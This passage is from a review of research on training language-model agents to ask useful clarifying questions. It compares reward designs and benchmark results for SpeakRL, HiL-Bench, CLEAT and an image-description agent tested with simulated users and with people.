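Pranav M R and colleagues describe CollabLLM's reward as a mix of task performance, efficiency and engagement, and note that its tests included open-ended writing with real users. Engagement is risky to reward by itself, because an assistant can become much more interactive without becoming much more useful. On CollabLLM's coding tasks, a model trained only to imitate example conversations scored 42 for interactivity, up from the original model's 22, but its pass rate rose only from 9.3% to 11.7%.

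### Rewarding the question itself

Simulating the future takes a lot of computing, so some researchers score the question directly. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a small Qwen model to put its private reasoning between one pair of markers and any clarifying question between another. Software hides the reasoning from the user and passes on the question. The reward has two parts:

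Reward = format + quality of the question

The model gets a format reward of 1 if it uses both pairs of markers correctly, and sometimes partial credit if it uses only one pair. Claude Sonnet 4 scores the question for relevance, clarity, specificity, fit with the conversation and whether it moves the task forward, but the model gets no reward for completing the task.

The format reward is meant to teach the model when to ask, but it gives partial credit at best to a reply that rightly asks nothing, because that reply leaves out the question markers. This problem doesn't show up in the training conversations, because the researchers wrote them so that the user's goal couldn't be settled without a question.

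The test tasks were bookings for things such as hotels, restaurants and trains, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the user.

| Model | Tasks completed | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen, imitation | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen, preference pairs | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen, SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

Learning to ask made conversations shorter, presumably because the model spent fewer turns going in the wrong direction. But the table is weak evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because SpeakRL beat preference training by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The preference pairs contrasted conversations that succeeded after a question with ones that failed without it, and that contrast may have been enough to teach the model to ask.

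Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not penalise needless questions, and that in other settings the model could learn to ask long or repetitive ones. Late in training, the model reasoned that it should confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups", which would be needless if the user had already given them.

Trinh and colleagues did include a penalty in their training experiment. They used HiL-Bench's database and programming tasks, each with several planted gaps. For each kind of task, they trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others. The reward for a task was

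Reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + gaps found / gaps in the task

A question is useful if it targets one of the planted gaps, and useless if it is irrelevant or asks again about a gap the agent has already resolved. The bonus for a useful question is three times the penalty for a useless one, so that the agent keeps asking questions early in training.

In a task with four gaps, finding one earns a reward of 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55. The agent therefore still gains reward overall if it wastes five questions to find one gap, and asking a question raises its expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is more than about 15%. An agent that found all four gaps with 20 questions would earn 0.6, while one that asked nothing would earn 0.

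The researchers also withhold the final part of the reward if the agent finds no gaps, though the share of gaps found would be zero in that case anyway. They say withholding it prevents the agent from learning never to ask, but the size of the rewards for finding gaps is what discourages silence.

The results in *HiL Bench* show clear improvement on the held-out tasks.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | After training |
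|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Database | tasks passed | 11% | 24% |
| Programming | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Programming | tasks passed | 1% | 7% |

The model's questions improved in both precision and recall, so it wasn't just asking more of them. On the database tasks, its Ask-F1 was close to the 44.5% that the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on the full set. On the programming tasks, it was still below all four leading models from the initial tests. The improvement in pass rates is less certain, because a rise of 6 points on 30 tasks means passing only about two more.

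The reward didn't depend on passing the task, so the higher pass rates suggest that the model used the answers it got. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary for Scale AI's blog, calls poor help-seeking "a training problem, not a capability problem". That is only partly convincing, since the trained model still failed 93% of the programming tasks, and some of those failures could come from weak programming rather than poor questions.

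### Rewarding the difference a question makes

Rewarding an assistant for asking about a detail deliberately left out of a task assumes that knowing the detail helps, which isn't always true in ordinary work. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking about the arrival time helps the agent choose between them, but asking about the airline doesn't.

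CLEAT measures this difference directly. During training, the researchers pause a practice conversation and continue it several times from that point, with the same hidden user goal each time. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it continues as it normally would, which may include asking something later.

Value of a question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

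Usually, two runs carry on without asking, two ask the most promising question and one asks something else. Suppose the runs that carry on score 0.6 and 0.8, the two that ask about the arrival time score 0.9 and 1.0, and the one that asks about the airline scores 0.7. Each question is worth its average score minus the average score for carrying on, so the arrival time question is worth 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 and the airline question is worth 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

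These scores train both the agent and a small added network, the controller. The controller learns to predict the value of a question from the conversation so far, and the agent learns from how each run compares with carrying on. When the system is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value. If that value is above zero, the controller asks the question. Otherwise, it leaves the rest of the conversation to the agent.

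The value of a question changes as the agent improves. In one example, a user asks for a program that reads a file of data and calculates "the average", without saying which column to average. The untrained agent always used the first column. After training, it wrote a program that let the user choose the column by name, so there was less reason to ask. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring the value of questions throughout training. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after its first round, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

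They also retrained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with several other methods. In the table, AskMind contains problems with missing information, and IN3 contains a mix of vague and clear requests.

| Training | AskMind: correct answers | IN3: missing details recovered | IN3: right choice whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| ordinary GRPO | 39.7% | 53.7% | 66.1% |
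| ACT | 45.3% | 51.2% | 66.1% |
| CollabLLM | 44.8% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| imitation | 43.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| CLEAT | 48.4% | 67.6% | 84.0% |

Models trained with ACT and CollabLLM gave better answers than the untrained model but were hardly better at choosing whether to ask. The researchers tested their own adaptations of these rival methods, so the original versions might do better. Ordinary GRPO barely helped on any of the three measures, perhaps because it rewards every question in a successful conversation, including those that made no difference.

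Part of CLEAT's advantage comes from a separate step that lists the missing details the agent could ask about. Given the same list, GRPO's choices on IN3 were right 70.0% of the time, which is still far below CLEAT's rate.

CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague requests in IN3, and it made the right choice on 83.95% of all requests. However, according to *CLAIM*, 88% of IN3's requests needed clarification. If that was also true of the requests used here, an agent that always asked would have been right 88% of the time, more often than CLEAT.

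The same assumption lets us estimate roughly how often CLEAT asked needlessly. Vague requests that it asked about would make up 75% of all requests (0.88 × 85.6%), which leaves about 9% for clear requests that it correctly did not ask about. Since 12% of the requests were clear, CLEAT would have asked needlessly about more than a quarter of them. It can tell vague requests from clear ones, but a user whose requests are mostly clear would notice the extra questions.

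CLEAT may also help larger models less. On AskMind, it beat ordinary GRPO in correct answers by 9.2 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 8.7 points with the model in the table, but by only 2.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Leading models are far larger than any of these.

### New kinds of task

A model that has learned to recognise missing information in general should ask better questions even on tasks unlike the ones it practised. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training a model on one kind of HiL-Bench task and testing it on the other. Training only on programming tasks raised the model's Ask-F1 on database tasks from 18% to about 30%. Training only on database tasks raised its Ask-F1 on programming tasks from 4% to about 12%. Both gains were a little less than half of what the model gained from training on the same kind of task it was tested on.

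Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it". But the model could also do better on the second kind of task for a simpler reason, which is that it has learned that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers. Both kinds of task have three to five planted gaps and use the same tool for asking, which rejects broad questions and answers one point at a time. Testing the trained model on tasks with nothing missing would help to separate these explanations, because a model that had learned only to expect gaps would still ask questions.

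Huang and colleagues kept two of their ten tests out of training. One is a guessing game like 20 Questions, in which CLEAT scored 57.7%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 54.9% for GRPO. In the other, the agent earns points by uncovering what a user wants. CLEAT scored 209 points, compared with 186 for the untrained model. These results suggest that some of the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But an agent has to ask questions to do well in either test, so neither shows whether it can recognise an unfamiliar task where it should proceed without asking.

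SpeakRL provides no evidence on this point, because Acikgoz and colleagues drew their training and test conversations from the same part of one dataset.

### From simulated users to people

An agent that practises with a simulator may learn to ask questions that only the simulator answers well. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an agent this way to produce images that matched what the user had in mind, then tested it with people.

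They started with long, precise descriptions of photographs and split each into separate details. They then hid between 1 and 15 of these details and had a language model write an ordinary request from the rest. The agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, asked a simulated user one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a full description of the image. Its reward was

Reward = hidden details in the final description / details hidden

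Each training step used eight requests, with 32 attempts at each. Comparing attempts at the same request filters out details that are easy to guess, because nearly every attempt gets them right whatever the agent asks.

When simulated users answered every question, the untrained agent recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained agent recovered 78.2%. When the agents couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

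In the study with people, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions one at a time. Participants could stop at any time and could earn a bonus for good matches. Each participant used both the untrained and the trained agent, in random order.

| Average per round | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
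|---|---|---|
| questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| time taken | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got closer matches with the trained agent while answering fewer questions, but the improvement was smaller than in simulation. Across four measures of similarity, the trained agent's advantage was between 0.04 and 0.20 with simulated users and between 0.01 and 0.03 with people. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because people wrote their own requests and usually stopped after a few questions.

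The trained agent's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so counting questions alone would exaggerate how much effort the training saved. The time saved is more convincing, but part of it may have been waiting time, since the trained agent generated about half as much text per round, most of it private reasoning. The researchers also measured similarity with software and didn't show that people were happier with the images.

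The task was unusually well suited to clarifying questions because participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer. In ordinary use, someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast may have no preference about the table until they see an image.

Participants also decided when to stop, so the study tested what the agent asked but not its timing. In simulated tests where the trained agent could decide when to stop, it asked 1.9 fewer questions on average with patient users and recovered fewer details. The number of questions was fixed during training, so the agent had no practice at stopping.

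### When the stakes or the cost of asking change

A model trained with the same penalty for every question learns a fixed threshold for asking. With a penalty of 0.10, for example, it would ask too often about the exchangeable ticket and too rarely about the non-refundable one.

None of these experiments tested whether a trained model adjusts its questioning when a mistake becomes more serious. In HiL-Bench, every gap is serious enough to make the agent fail the task, so the model had no training in telling serious gaps from minor ones. Pranav M R and colleagues estimated how important each detail was but trained the agent with equal weights. Weighting details equally and weighting them by importance gave almost identical scores, so their data would have been a poor test of how stakes affect questioning.

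They came closer to testing a change in the downside of asking when they trained a second agent with simulated users who might stop answering at any point. This should have taught it to ask the most valuable questions first. When both agents were tested with impatient users, the second recovered 65.9% of the hidden details and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%, so training with impatient users had no clear benefit.

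CLEAT's scoring can include a penalty for each question, but Huang and colleagues set it to zero unless a benchmark specified one, and they didn't vary it. Their controller predicts how much a question will improve the result and asks if the prediction is above zero. A designer could raise that threshold to c/L. If the controller predicted a gain of 0.20 for the Newport question, it would ask before buying the non-refundable ticket, where the threshold is 0.02, but would buy the exchangeable ticket without asking, because the threshold there is 0.40.

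For this to work, the size of the prediction has to be right, whereas with a threshold of zero, only the sign has to be right. The agent would also need to know the stakes. A designer could train this by giving the agent the same request under different refund rules and subtracting from its reward the time that each question and mistake would waste. An agent that asked equally often under every rule would then earn less reward than one that read the rules first.
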